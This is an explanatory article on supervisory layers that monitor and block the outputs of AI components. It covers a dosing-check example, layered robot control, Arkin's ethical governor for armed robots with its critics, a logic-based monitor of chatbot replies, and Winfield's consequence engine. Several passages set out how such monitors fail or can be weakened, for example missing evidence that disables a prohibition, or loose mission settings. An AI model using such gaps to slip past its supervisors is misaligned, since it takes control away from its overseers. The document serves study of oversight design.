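# Layered AI architectures with a reflective supervisor over symbolic and black-box components

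## What is a supervisory layer, and what does it supervise?

A supervisory layer, or supervisor, is the part of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that monitors the working components and can select, check, block or replace their outputs. A hospital's dosing program, a delivery robot and a chatbot that runs software tools may each contain one. Some of the supervised components are sets of rules that a person can read line by line. Others are neural networks, which are programs with up to billions of numerical settings adjusted by training on examples. Designers who add a supervisor usually hope it will let people keep control of the whole system, including the parts that nobody understands in detail.

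The idea of a supervisory layer is older than today's neural networks. In the 1980s, roboticists stacked control layers on top of one another, while computer scientists and theorists of mind worked out how a program might examine its own reasoning. The two groups drew similar diagrams, but the top layer had a different function in each.

### The components and their opacity

A knowledge-based component holds its knowledge as rules, logic or explicit models that a person can read, such as "If the kidneys filter poorly, give no more than 50 mg." It can print the rules and facts behind an answer, and an engineer who finds a bad rule can change it and work out roughly what else will change. Its weakness is coverage, because somebody has to write every rule. In a case that no author foresaw, the component either gives no answer or applies a rule where its author would have made an exception. Smith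 (1982), in the doctoral thesis *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, judged that the expert systems of the time (programs built on written specialist knowledge) had been fairly successful but suffered from "a narrowness and inflexibility" in how they reasoned.

A black-box component is usually a trained neural network. Its inputs and outputs are visible, but its parts don't show the reasons for an output. Even an engineer with full access can inspect every number in the network and still not find the ones that represent weak kidneys. Networks are useful because they learn patterns in images, speech and untidy records that nobody has managed to write down, and because they give usable answers to many inputs that no rule covers. They also fail without warning. A network trained mostly on patients with healthy kidneys will still produce a dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing,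 and that dose will look like any other output.

Opacity is the degree to which people cannot tell why a component gave an output or predict what it will do next. Someone can do one without the other. A radiologist may learn to predict which scans a network will flag without learning why. The people who wrote a rule base with forty thousand interacting rules may be able to trace how it reached each answer, yet fail to predict the next one. People can read the rules of a knowledge-based component, but how transparent that makes it depends on its size and on how its rules interact.

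*Metareasoning* (Cox and Raja, 2008), a short paper meant to give researchers a common vocabulary, distinguishes three levels. At the ground level, a system acts in the world. At the object level, it reasons about which action to take. At the meta level, which corresponds to the supervisor, it monitors and controls that reasoning. The paper's basic example is a planner that always has a current best plan and can improve it by running longer. The meta level repeatedly decides whether to continue planning. If the expected improvement justifies the extra time, the planner continues; otherwise, the system executes its current plan. The meta level can make this decision without observing the outside world.

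### One dose, step by step

The following case is invented, including the drug and all the numbers.

A 74-year-old woman comes into hospital with an infection. The dosing system reads her record, which contains her weight, her diagnosis, her other medicines and a blood test showing that her kidneys filter at about a quarter of the normal rate. A neural network trained on past prescriptions proposes a dose of 80 mg and gives no reason. A rule base reads the same record and returns a ceiling of 50 mg, together with the rule on weak kidneys and the blood value that triggered it. The supervisor compares the two figures and, because the proposed dose is above the ceiling, stops the order before the pharmacy receives it and pages the doctor on duty. The doctor sees both figures, the rule and the blood value. She knows that this drug leaves the body through the kidneys and would build up at 80 mg,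 so she orders 40 mg. The supervisor records the disagreement and her decision.

The designers chose not to have the supervisor cut the dose to 50 mg by itself, because 50 mg is only the maximum the rule permits and the right dose for this patient may be lower.

That supervisor contained no pharmacology and no account of how the network arrives at a dose, and anyone can read its comparison and predict when it will block an order. But it depended entirely on the rule and the blood test. If the test is missing from the record, the rule does not apply, so the rule base returns no ceiling and the 80 mg order goes through. If the test is a week old and the kidneys have since recovered, the network may have been right, and the block has taken a few minutes of the doctor's time and delayed the patient's treatment.

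This supervisor is not reflective either. A reflective supervisor reasons about the outside world and also uses a model of the system itself, including its abilities, past behaviour or goals. The log could be the start of such a model. If doctors had lowered the network's dose for 18 of the last 20 patients with weak kidneys, a reflective version could use that record to stop sending such patients to the network. The doctor would then be relying on a new assumption, that the next patient resembles those 20.

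### Powers and positions

Supervisors have four basic powers, and most designs use only some of them. One is selection, which means deciding which component handles a case or which component's answer counts. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Sloman (2008) argues on engineering grounds that a system that must work in many contexts is often simpler with a separate module for each class of situation and one meta-level module that switches between them. Otherwise, every module has to keep testing whether it should continue and which other module should take over, which is wasteful and invites errors.

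A supervisor questions a proposal by sending it back with a request, such as to run again with the missing blood test, show the rule, or spend longer on the search. In Cox and Raja's planner, the meta level does this when it orders more planning. A supervisor blocks a proposal by stopping it from taking effect, and escalates by handing the decision to a person or to a more careful process. It may also replace an answer, which combines blocking with selecting.

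These powers have different requirements. A supervisor that blocks needs only a test for what is unacceptable, while one that selects needs some estimate of which component is better on this kind of case. Questioning a component helps only if it can return something more informative. Escalation requires a doctor with the time and information to decide. Blocking is often the safe choice, but it can be harmful when a patient needs treatment, as when someone with a serious infection receives no drug because two components disagreed.

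A supervisor can also act at any of three points. Before the work starts, it has the case but no answer yet, and can route the kidney patient away from the network. During the work, it can monitor partial results and cut off an unproductive line of reasoning. Between decision and action, it has a finished proposal to check and the last chance to stop it, as in the dosing case.

The type of component matters most in this middle position. Cox and Raja describe monitoring that collects performance data, which the meta level uses to build a profile of how well each decision procedure has done. They also describe monitoring of the reasoning itself. Cox and Ram's program Meta-AQUA, which read stories and tried to explain odd events in them, kept an explicit record of its own decisions. When an explanation failed, a learning component used the record to work out why the reasoning had gone wrong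 and set goals for what to learn next. A supervisor can do this only if the object level produces such a record. A rule base can easily produce one, but a network does not by default, so its supervisor has to work largely from past performance statistics and the network's outputs.

### Layers that plan and layers that watch

Rodney Brooks's robots are the usual starting point for layered control. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divides control by behaviour, into levels of competence numbered 0 to 7, whereas most designers of mobile robots had used a chain from sensing through modelling and planning to movement. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders, level 2 explores and level 3 builds maps. Engineers build and debug the lowest layer and then never alter it. The next layer can read data inside the layer below and inject its own data, which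 suppresses the normal flow. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because the higher layer subsumes, or takes over, the role of the lower one.

In subsumption, one layer can block another simply by overriding its signal on a wire, but no layer holds a description of how another is performing. Even the top layer, level 7, reasons only about the behaviour of objects in the world and changes the robot's plans accordingly. When a higher layer fails to produce a result in time, the lower layer's output stands, and the robot falls back on simpler but sensible behaviour. That suits a robot exploring an office, but a safety supervisor would have to reverse this default, because in the hospital it would let the 80 mg order through whenever the supervisor was slow.

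Letting upper layers override lower ones also caused engineering problems. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, a review of robot control from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, quoted a 1991 critique by Hartley and Pipitone, who had experimented with subsumption. They found that because upper layers interfere with the internals of lower ones, designers cannot develop the layers separately, and a small change at the bottom can force a redesign of the whole controller. They added that the low level should sometimes override the high one. Gat also reported that there was no record of Herbert, the soda-can-collecting robot that marked the high point of subsumption, ever completing a retrieval without a flaw.

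Several groups arrived at the three-layer architecture at about the same time, and Gat credits R. James Firby's 1989 thesis with the earliest description. The bottom layer, the controller, ties sensors directly to motors in fast feedback loops and keeps almost no memory. The middle layer, the sequencer, uses a memory of what has happened so far to choose which behaviour the controller should run next. The top layer, the deliberator, uses predictions of the future for slow work such as searching for a route, and the robot may switch behaviours several times before it produces an answer. Higher layers are slower, but they are not always in charge. In Gat's own system, ATLANTIS, the sequencer controls the deliberator and calls on it when it needs an answer.

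Alfred, one of these robots, entered a 1993 robot contest and was the only machine to complete an event that involved delivering coffee in a maze. Its deliberator planned paths and matched the turns the robot had made against a map. Its safety routine ran constantly in the lowest layer, backing the robot up after a forward collision, stopping it for a nearby obstacle, and slowing it for one further away. The part that could stop the robot at any time was therefore among the simplest and fastest in the system.

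These designs do include limited supervision. Gat required controllers to "fail cognizantly", meaning that a behaviour may fail but must detect the failure so that the layers above can take corrective action. When an obstacle lay directly ahead, Alfred's basic avoidance routine had no reason to turn left rather than right, so it made no turn and left the choice to the sequencer. This escalation worked because engineers could list in advance the situations that a sonar routine cannot resolve. Such a list is much harder to draw up for a trained network.

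The other line begins with the question of how a program could reason about its own reasoning. Smith called the prevailing answer the reflection hypothesis: if a program can reason about the world by manipulating representations of the world, it could reason about itself by manipulating representations of its own operations and structures. Smith's thesis turned this into a working programming language, 3-LISP, with three requirements. At any point in a computation, a program must be able to inspect and change a full description of the state of its reasoning. The computation must be able to resume as the changed description specifies. The procedures that do the inspecting must also be open to inspection, to any depth. Smith defined 3-LISP as an infinite tower of processors, each running the one below it, and showed that a finite machine can implement the tower.

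Smith reported motives for reflective systems that already included much of the later case for supervisors. Researchers had argued that people would find a reflective system easier to trust if it could report how it reached its decisions, and easier to improve because they could give it advice. But Smith warned that the ability to reason about reasoning would not by itself produce systems that do it well. Smith also pointed out that a reflective language does not make the computer running it reflective, because the self-description covers one level and leaves the machinery below it unexamined. A further limit is that 3-LISP can give an exact description of itself only because its designer wrote down a complete procedural theory of the language, and nobody has a comparable theory of how a large trained network arrives at its answers.

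A supervisor may not need to understand the component it supervises. In *B-Brains*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1987) proposed dividing a mind in two. The A-brain connects to the outside world, and the B-brain connects only to the A-brain. B makes A stop if it keeps repeating itself, and moves it to a higher-level view if it is lost in detail. The book's *Glossary and Bibliography* compares B to a manager, who can supervise without understanding how A works or what problems it is solving. This is probably the earliest clear statement in this literature that an opaque component can have a useful supervisor.

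However, the faults on Minsky's list (loops, confusion and the wrong level of detail) are all visible in the pattern of activity. A network that settles promptly on 80 mg shows none of them, so a pure B-brain would have no reason to intervene. Minsky also saw that B might wrongly interrupt a task such as adding up a long column of numbers, which looks from outside like a repetitive loop. He warned that the system might become unstable if A and B watched each other too closely, and noted that a C-brain could watch B.

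Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, combined the two lines in one architecture. *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management* (Sloman, 1998) describes reactive mechanisms, deliberative mechanisms and meta-management, which monitors and controls the other processes, together with one or more global alarm systems. The reactive and deliberative mechanisms correspond roughly to the bottom and top layers of Gat's robots. In the 2008 paper, Sloman describes an alarm as a module that is always on and can redirect many other modules at once. It has to be quick, so it relies on pattern recognition that may be crude, and it will sometimes fire wrongly or miss a real emergency. One job of meta-management is to decide when an alarm may interrupt.

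Sloman grouped Brooks's subsumption with Minsky's brains as examples of adding a mechanism that monitors and modifies another. The grouping is defensible, since Brooks's higher layers do read and override the lower ones, but it blurs the difference that matters most for supervision. A subsumption layer overrides because it has a different job to do in the world, while Minsky's B-brain overrides because of something it has detected about the A-brain. Supervision in this second sense, of a system's own reasoning, comes from Smith, Minsky and Sloman, and continues in more recent designs such as Lewis and Sarkadi's reflective agent.

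Sloman also acknowledged that self-monitoring can fail. Introspection is a kind of perception, so what a monitor perceives may differ from what is happening inside the system. Higher monitors can watch lower ones, but the number of layers is limited in practice. Catriona Kennedy, who worked with Sloman, arranged monitors in a ring instead. Several of them guarded the same software against intruders and also watched one another. Each could restore a damaged module from its original code, so an intruder had to disable all of them at once to escape detection. This kind of repair requires a correct original, and there is none on file for a disputed dose.

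### Two claims about the layer

Advocates of supervisory layers claim that the layer makes the whole system controllable, meaning that people can predict, limit, stop and change what the system does even when the components beneath the layer are black boxes. The dosing case supports this claim about as well as any example could. Nobody in that hospital could explain the 80 mg dose, but the order still stopped at a threshold that a doctor can read and a pharmacist can change.

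Critics claim that the layer merely moves the opacity up a level. The comparison in the dosing case was simple because someone had already written the ceiling. Without it, the supervisor would have to judge whether 80 mg is sensible for this particular woman, all things considered. That would take much of the skill the hospital bought the network for, and the skill would most likely come from a second network. The doctor would then receive a warning from one black box about another, with no rule on the screen to explain it.

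The two claims are not strict opposites. A supervisor can stop most bad orders even if nobody can read it, and being perfectly readable doesn't prevent it from checking the wrong thing. Much depends on how fully people can specify in advance what the supervisor should look for, and on what happens in cases they did not foresee.

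## How does a supervisor check actions against written rules?

The hospital supervisor compared one number with one written limit. A machine that moves through the world usually needs many rules, and software that uses sensor data to determine which ones apply at a given moment. In 2009, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his group published an early and much-debated design of this kind for armed robots. They called it an ethical governor, after the device James Watt invented to keep steam engines within safe limits.

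In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe the governor as a "bolt-on component" between the robot's controller and its actuators, the parts that move the robot and release its weapons. The controller proposes an action, and the governor passes, changes or suppresses it. Because the governor needs only the proposal and some evidence about the surroundings, the controller could in principle be a black box.

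Formally, let P be the set of all actions the robot could take, and let one subset of P contain the lethal actions that break the rules. The governor must keep every action in that subset from reaching the actuators, by replacing it with an acceptable alternative or with the null response, which means doing nothing.

### From a sensor reading to a permission

The governor relies on the robot's perception system to assign each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a number for how certain that class is. Each mission has a certainty threshold for firing. If the threshold is 0.95 and the robot classes the people in a truck as combatants with a certainty of 0.90, it can move to get a better view, but it cannot fire.

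Software called the evidence generator combines this result with the mission map, the proposed action and any outside intelligence to produce a list of logical assertions. Examples are "the target is identified", "the target is inside the kill zone" (an area where the mission's orders allow attacks) and "the target is near a medical facility". This step discards some information. With a threshold of 0.95, certainties of 0.96 and 0.999 produce the same assertion, so the rules treat the two targets alike.

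An interpreter next applies the stored rules to the assertions. Some rules are prohibitions, which describe attacks that the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement forbid. Others are obligations, which come only from the rules of engagement and describe targets that the robot has orders to attack. With F for prohibitions and O for obligations, the governor permits an attack only if this expression is true:

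not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₘ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₙ)

The governor permits an attack only if every prohibition is false and at least one obligation is true. Otherwise, it suppresses the attack and the robot continues its mission. The governor also sends the rule that stopped the attack to the human operator and to the robot's planner, which can look for another course.

Requiring an obligation makes inaction the default. In Brooks's robots, by contrast, a lower layer's output took effect unless something overrode it. But missing evidence has opposite effects on the obligations and prohibitions in the expression. The robot does not fire without evidence that an obligation applies, but without evidence that a hospital is nearby, the prohibition on attacking hospitals stays false and does not stop it from firing.

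### One rule in detail

The governor stores each rule as a record with fixed fields. The record for cultural landmarks looks roughly like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
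| Logical form | Target is identified AND target is near a cultural landmark |

The interpreter evaluates the logical form of every active rule. The descriptions let a human operator learn which law stopped the robot without reading any logic.

The description protects the building, but the logical form also protects a fighter standing near it. The rule doesn't define how many metres count as near. Somebody has to choose that number, and it is set in the software that produces the assertions, so a person who reads only the rule won't find it. If a small graveyard is missing from both the map and the sensor data, the prohibition evaluates to false, much as the missing blood test disabled the dosing rule.

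An attack that passes the rules must also be proportionate, meaning the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive relative to the military gain. The governor searches for the combination of weapon and release position that is likely to stop the target with the least harm to civilians and their property. A table sets how much harm is acceptable for a target of a given military importance. If every option breaks a prohibition or exceeds that limit, the governor suppresses the attack.

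The group's first published listing of the whole procedure went straight from this search to the attack, with no branch for a failed search, although the surrounding text described that case correctly. The later listing by Arkin and colleagues includes that branch. A reader can find the omission in the first listing by working through about twenty lines, which is a kind of check nobody can do on a trained network.

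### What the simulator showed

The group tested a prototype in MissionLab, software for specifying and simulating robot missions. The simulated robot was a drone whose controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so only the governor could restrain the drone.

In one scenario, the drone found enemy fighters gathered at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The assertions included that the target was identified and near a cultural landmark, so the landmark prohibition applied. The governor suppressed the attack and reported the reason. The scenario loosely followed a 2006 case in which, according to the Associated Press, the US military also declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

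In another scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition applied, and the rules included an obligation to attack convoys. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged the hospital or the apartments, and eventually found one that spared both but might still have killed the people in the taxi. It allowed that risk because the table permitted limited harm for a target of that importance. The group described the table's values as purely hypothetical.

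These runs show that the logic executes as intended, but not how often it would be right, because the group wrote the rules and chose the scenarios, and the drone had identified its targets correctly before the governor started. The test also didn't include a physical robot or a learned controller that might have proposed something unexpected.

### Who may change the rules

The governor keeps the laws of war in a long-term memory and the rules of engagement for the current mission in a short-term one. Changing the long-term memory requires "two-key" permission, meaning that no one can do it alone.

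Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, add a program called the responsibility advisor, meant to establish before a mission who is responsible for it. The advisor first checks the operator's authorisation and last training date. The operator chooses a mission that a superior has already approved, then reads its obligations in plain text alongside related cases from the news and accepts them one at a time. The advisor then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the training date. Finally, the operator types his or her name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

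The design also allows overrides, and it makes stopping the robot much easier than making it fire. A single operator can forbid an attack at once. If the governor has blocked an attack, two people must each send a coded authorisation to override it, after the operator has read and ticked off every rule the attack would break. The program then automatically notifies higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out this second override, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

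They express the combined result as an exclusive "or": the robot may fire if the governor permits it or the operator overrides, but not both. Taken literally, that formula is dangerous. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it, so the robot cannot fire. If an ambulance then arrives and the governor withdraws its permission, the override is still on, so the formula now permits the robot to fire. A working system would need separate commands for stopping and for firing, as the two-key requirement already suggests.

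The evidence for the advisor is limited. An experimenter played a naive user in two scenarios, and the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The group did not settle whether the advice would make soldiers follow the law more closely. A ticked box proves that a rule appeared on the screen, but the operator may not have understood it.

Arkin and colleagues also kept neural networks and similar learning methods out of the ethical components. One of these components, the ethical adaptor, may change the rules, but only in ways that people can inspect, and the operator must be told of the changes before the next mission. The adaptor also adds a small reflective element to a design whose rules otherwise concern only the target and its surroundings. After each attack, it compares the harm that the governor predicted with the harm that the robot and people on the ground observed.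 If the result is worse than predicted, the adaptor adds points to a running total. As the total rises, it switches off weapons, starting with the most destructive. When the total reaches its maximum, the robot can do only work such as reconnaissance until people have reviewed the mission.

The designers call this total "guilt", but say the robot feels nothing. In their worked example, the governor predicted no civilian harm, but two civilians died and a building was badly damaged. Before scaling, the deaths added 2 points, the underestimate of casualties added 50 and the underestimate of building damage added 25. The weights are arbitrary placeholders, but with weights like these the total mainly measures how wrong the predictions were. That is a sensible reason to trust the predictor less, although it works only after people have died and only if somebody detects the harm.

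### The assumption about perception

A rule check is reliable only if the assertions supplied to it are accurate. Every readable supervisor above an opaque perception system has this problem. Arkin and colleagues, who designed the governor, assume that robots will one day identify targets accurately, but concede that this is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expect better sensors, faster computing and data from many viewpoints to enable machines to exceed human performance.

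Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, considered that assumption fatal. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he called the governor a "back-end system" that depends entirely on perception systems that others have yet to develop. He also argued that better cameras would not be enough, because a programmer needs a definition of a civilian and the law has none that can be coded. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and the 1949 convention relies on common sense. Sharkey overstated his case in writing that the governor had no inference engine, since the prototype contained a simple logic interpreter. But his main objection stands, because an interpreter can only draw conclusions from the assertions it receives.

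Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) makes a similar argument with an example. A frightened mother runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier can recognise her fear and the children's game, whereas a robot might register one person running towards it and two armed individuals. The governor could then apply its rules correctly and still permit an attack, because the "combatant" label it received as input was wrong.

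The critics also objected to the proportionality step. Sharkey wrote that software already helped with the easy problem of choosing the weapon and aim that do the least damage. The hard problem, he wrote, is deciding whether the military gain justifies any attack at all, which calls for a responsible human commander. Human Rights Watch pointed to the Red Cross commentary on the law, which treats proportionality as a matter of common sense and good faith.

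Somebody has to write the governor's answer to the hard problem into the table before the mission. One advantage is that anyone who thinks the taxi's occupants should have counted for more can find the relevant entry and dispute it. The drawback is that the table has only five levels of military importance and four of civilian harm, so the governor cannot account for something nobody thought to include, such as the effect of a strike on the local population, as a commander could.

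The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) that the comparison with Watt's device hides a conflict of interest for the people who design and operate the robot. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast destroys itself. An army may want both a lawful robot and a victory, and it also sets the certainty threshold, the kill zones and the importance of each target. A loose setting would weaken the governor without breaking any of its rules. The two-key procedure guards the stored laws of war against such pressure but protects the mission settings much less.

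In his reply, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin called the work "baby-steps" and did not claim to have a solution an army could field. He listed target identification among the "profound technological challenges" that remain, and he supported a moratorium until such weapons meet international standards. But he opposed an outright ban because he thought robots should be compared with human soldiers. A robot that doesn't need to protect itself can wait when it is unsure, and it doesn't feel anger or fear. He thought using robots would save civilian lives if they followed the law better than soldiers do in narrow, well-defined situations.

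Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, by the US Army Surgeon General's Office, as evidence of how human troops behave. About 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Forty-five percent of the soldiers and 60 percent of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

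Human performance is a fair standard, but the survey supports only part of the case. It concerns people who mostly knew whom they were mistreating. A governor could plausibly prevent that kind of wrong because its rules don't weaken under stress. But the critics were worried about a robot that mistakes a child for a fighter. Arkin gave reasons to expect progress on that problem, but offered no measurements of how a governed robot compares with a soldier.

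*Programmed to Obey* (Shany, 2025) argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than humans do. An earlier example from Human Rights Watch shows why someone might hold this view. The law may permit a soldier to shoot a child who is aiming a gun, but a soldier who thinks of his own children may still hold fire and try to capture the child. A governor that follows its rules exactly cannot make that choice unless someone has written it into the rules.

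### Learning the rules from cases

In an interview with Robohub, Arkin said that the architecture was meant to be general and that his group had developed a health care version to help manage relationships between patients and caregivers. For warfare, Arkin and colleagues could use simple logic because the laws of war are fairly clear about what they require and forbid, but they expected health care to need deeper reasoning. Many organisations have only a code of conduct that requires honesty or fidelity, and a programmer cannot turn "be honest" directly into a test.

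*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that checks customer service chats against ethical rules. The monitor is a separate layer that can watch a chatbot or a human employee. One program extracts each answer from the chat, and another translates it into a logical statement. A third applies the ethical rules, which are written in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for sets of conclusions consistent with the given facts and rules. If an answer breaks a rule, the monitor sends the chatbot or employee a warning with the justification.

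In their example, a customer asks about the features of a product and the chatbot replies that it is environmentally friendly. The claim has nothing to do with this product and serves only to push the sale. The translator turns the reply into `environmentally_friendly(productX)`, which a hand-written list marks as a sensitive slogan. The monitor then applies this rule:

`unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).`

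The sign `:-` means "if". An answer V is unethical if it is a sensitive slogan and nothing shows that it is relevant. Here, `not` is satisfied whenever the solver cannot establish that the slogan is relevant, even if nobody has shown that it is irrelevant. The monitor has no information on relevance, so it classifies the reply as unethical. If someone later adds a fact stating that the slogan is relevant, the solver withdraws the verdict.

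This treatment of missing information could fix the weakness in Arkin's landmark rule. The original rule permits an attack when the map is incomplete, whereas a prohibition on attacking any target "not shown to be clear of landmarks" would prevent it. The stricter rule would also stop many lawful attacks, and every designer of a rule-based supervisor has to make this trade-off for each condition.

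The monitor learned the slogan rule from labelled cases, not from the company's code. When the solver reaches no verdict, the monitor prompts a human expert to label the case as ethical or unethical and to supply further details. Inductive logic programming then searches for a rule that fits the labelled cases and the background facts. The monitor adds the new rule to its store and evaluates the case again.

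Additional labelled cases narrow the search for a rule, as an invented example shows. Suppose the expert has labelled only the reply above. Both the rule "every sensitive slogan is unethical" and the rule about irrelevant slogans fit that label. Then another customer asks which product pollutes least, the chatbot gives the same reply, and the expert labels it ethical. Of the two rules, only the one about irrelevant slogans fits both labels.

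Learning rules this way has clear advantages over training a neural network on the same labels, because it can work from a few examples and produces rules that a manager can read, correct or delete. If the search had stopped at "every sensitive slogan is unethical", a reader would probably have spotted the mistake before the rule blocked honest answers about pollution. Dyoub and colleagues add that a separate layer lets engineers test the ethical component independently of the chatbot.

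A readable rule can still be wrong, and a learned rule has less authority than one taken from a law. The landmark prohibition includes its source, and Arkin's group required a developer to take responsibility for each rule before anyone used it in the field. The slogan rule depends on the judgement of whoever labelled the cases, and it enters the store as soon as the search produces it, without the kind of review Arkin required between missions. Like any large rule base, a store of learned rules also becomes harder to predict as it grows.

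The learning method also requires engineers to declare which terms a rule may contain before the search starts. If no term stands for "the customer is a child", no number of labelled cases can produce a rule that protects children. A neural network might pick up such a pattern from the wording of the questions, but nobody could confirm that it had.

Dyoub and colleagues tested their prototype on only "a very small set of examples" and reported no accuracy figures. They said the shortage of labelled cases was a main obstacle and left open whether the learned rules were complete. Their translator could handle only simple sentences, so the monitor has a version of the governor's perception problem, with language instead of camera images. The prototype also examined each answer after the customer had received it. The researchers proposed that a later version could check answers before they were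 sent and block the bad ones, which would make it a governor in Arkin's sense.

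## How does a supervisor check actions by simulating their consequences?

Arkin's governor and the chat monitor both compare the current situation with conditions written in advance. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at the University of the West of England in Bristol, and his colleagues instead used a supervisor that predicts what each available action would lead to and then judges the predictions. They called it a consequence engine. In a talk published as *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025), Winfield traced the idea to an everyday case. Someone who sees a stranger about to walk into a hole in the pavement will probably intervene, and can do so only by predicting where the stranger's next steps lead.

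### Inside the engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a robot whose consequence engine runs alongside its ordinary controller. The robot would still function without the engine.

The engine runs in a loop. A tracking system supplies the positions and movements of the robot and everything nearby. The engine copies these into an internal model, a simulator containing the surroundings, the robot's body and a copy of its controller. It simulates one possible action for a few seconds, records the outcome, resets the simulator to the present moment and simulates the next action. An evaluator gives each outcome a danger score. Once every action has a score, a separate layer of safety and ethical logic applies a rule to the scores, and the result limits or changes the controller's choice of action.

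The copied controller makes the engine reflective in a limited sense, because the engine reasons with a model of the robot itself. Nobody has to understand the controller, since the engine only needs to run it. In principle, the controller could be a trained network. The simulation would then show how the network responds to simulated sensor readings, although the network might respond differently to real ones.

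The simplest version of the engine only removes options. In *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield wrote that the engine "tells [the robot] what not to do". In an example from *Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014), a robot has a wall to its left and a hole straight ahead. The simulator predicts that the robot will crash if it turns left and fall into the hole if it goes ahead, but will be safe if it turns right or stands still. The engine passes the two safe actions to the controller, which chooses to turn right because that brings the robot closer to its goal.

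### A person walking towards a hole

The published example adds a person who is walking towards the hole without seeing it. The evaluator now scores each action separately for the robot and the person. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means falling into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |
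| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |

Winfield and colleagues' rule first compares the person's danger scores across the robot's possible actions. If the scores are all the same, the engine outputs the actions that are safe for the robot. If they differ, it outputs the action least dangerous to the person. Here the scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the engine picks ahead right. The robot bumps into the person, who doesn't reach the hole. A rule that protected only the robot would have chosen ahead left or standing still.

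The group noted the resemblance to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot from injuring a human or, through inaction, letting one come to harm. They did not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

In the 2025 talk, Winfield also described the winning action as the one with the lowest combined score. Adding the two columns gives 10, 20, 8 and 10, so ahead right wins again, but the two rules can disagree. If the collision damaged the robot more, scoring 7 for the robot instead of 4, the combined score would rise to 11, and a robot that minimised the total would let the person fall. A robot that put the person first would still choose the collision. Oddly, it would also let itself be destroyed to lower the person's danger from 2 to 1.

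Putting the person first also means that the engine, which could previously only forbid actions, can now make the robot leave its course and drive at someone. This matters for Winfield's claim, in a 2014 chapter, that a robot with the engine cannot be less safe than the same robot without it. Winfield considered two kinds of error. If the engine wrongly rejects a safe action, the robot is more cautious than it needs to be, and if it wrongly accepts a dangerous one, the robot does only what it would have done anyway.

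The two errors can occur together, even though each half of the argument is plausible. If a tracking fault places the wall on the robot's right when it is on the left, the engine rejects the safe right turn and accepts the left turn. The robot then hits a wall that its controller would have avoided on its own. The argument fails completely for an engine that can choose a collision, because if the person was about to stop at the edge of the hole, the engine will have caused the only injury.

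### The 2014 experiments

Winfield and colleagues tested the design on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One robot had the engine. Another stood in for the person. It drove straight ahead and swerved around obstacles, but it could not detect the hole, a 60 by 60 cm square that existed only in software. The researchers gave the hole's location to the robot with the engine, and a camera system tracked the robots' positions.

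The engine had half a second for each cycle. Its simulator, which ran on a laptop with a wireless link to the robot, was about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement per cycle. The group simulated each action for 10 seconds, long enough for the stand-in to travel 0.7 metres. This left time to test about 30 actions per cycle. Simulating 20 seconds for each action would have cut that number to 15.

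The actual scoring was more elaborate than the table shows. The possible actions were movements to points on a grid around the hole and the goal. One function gave better scores to points near the robot's goal. When the simulator predicted danger for the stand-in, a second, stronger function gave better scores to points near the stand-in.

In the first trial, the robot with the engine drove alone to a goal beyond the hole and avoided the hole every time. In the second, the stand-in headed for the hole. The robot left its path, drove close enough to make the stand-in swerve away, and then continued to its goal. It succeeded in every run, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs for either trial.

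The rescue was also gentler than the example suggests. Winfield explained in 2025 that the score of 4 stood for ordinary obstacle avoidance, with no impact. The robot could save the stand-in only because the stand-in moved out of its way, which a person looking at a phone might not do.

The third trial added a second stand-in, so that two "people" approached the hole at about the same time. The group ran it 33 times. Winfield's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014) reports that the robot saved one of them in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. The paper's percentages agree with this count, with at least one rescue in about 58 percent of runs and two in 9 percent.

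In the runs where the robot saved neither stand-in, it had enough time to save one. In the videos, it started towards one, turned towards the other and arrived too late for both. Winfield called this dithering. The engine chose afresh every half-second, with no record of its earlier choices, so a slight change in the positions could reverse its choice. In the successful runs, chance differences in timing or position made one stand-in appear to be in danger first.

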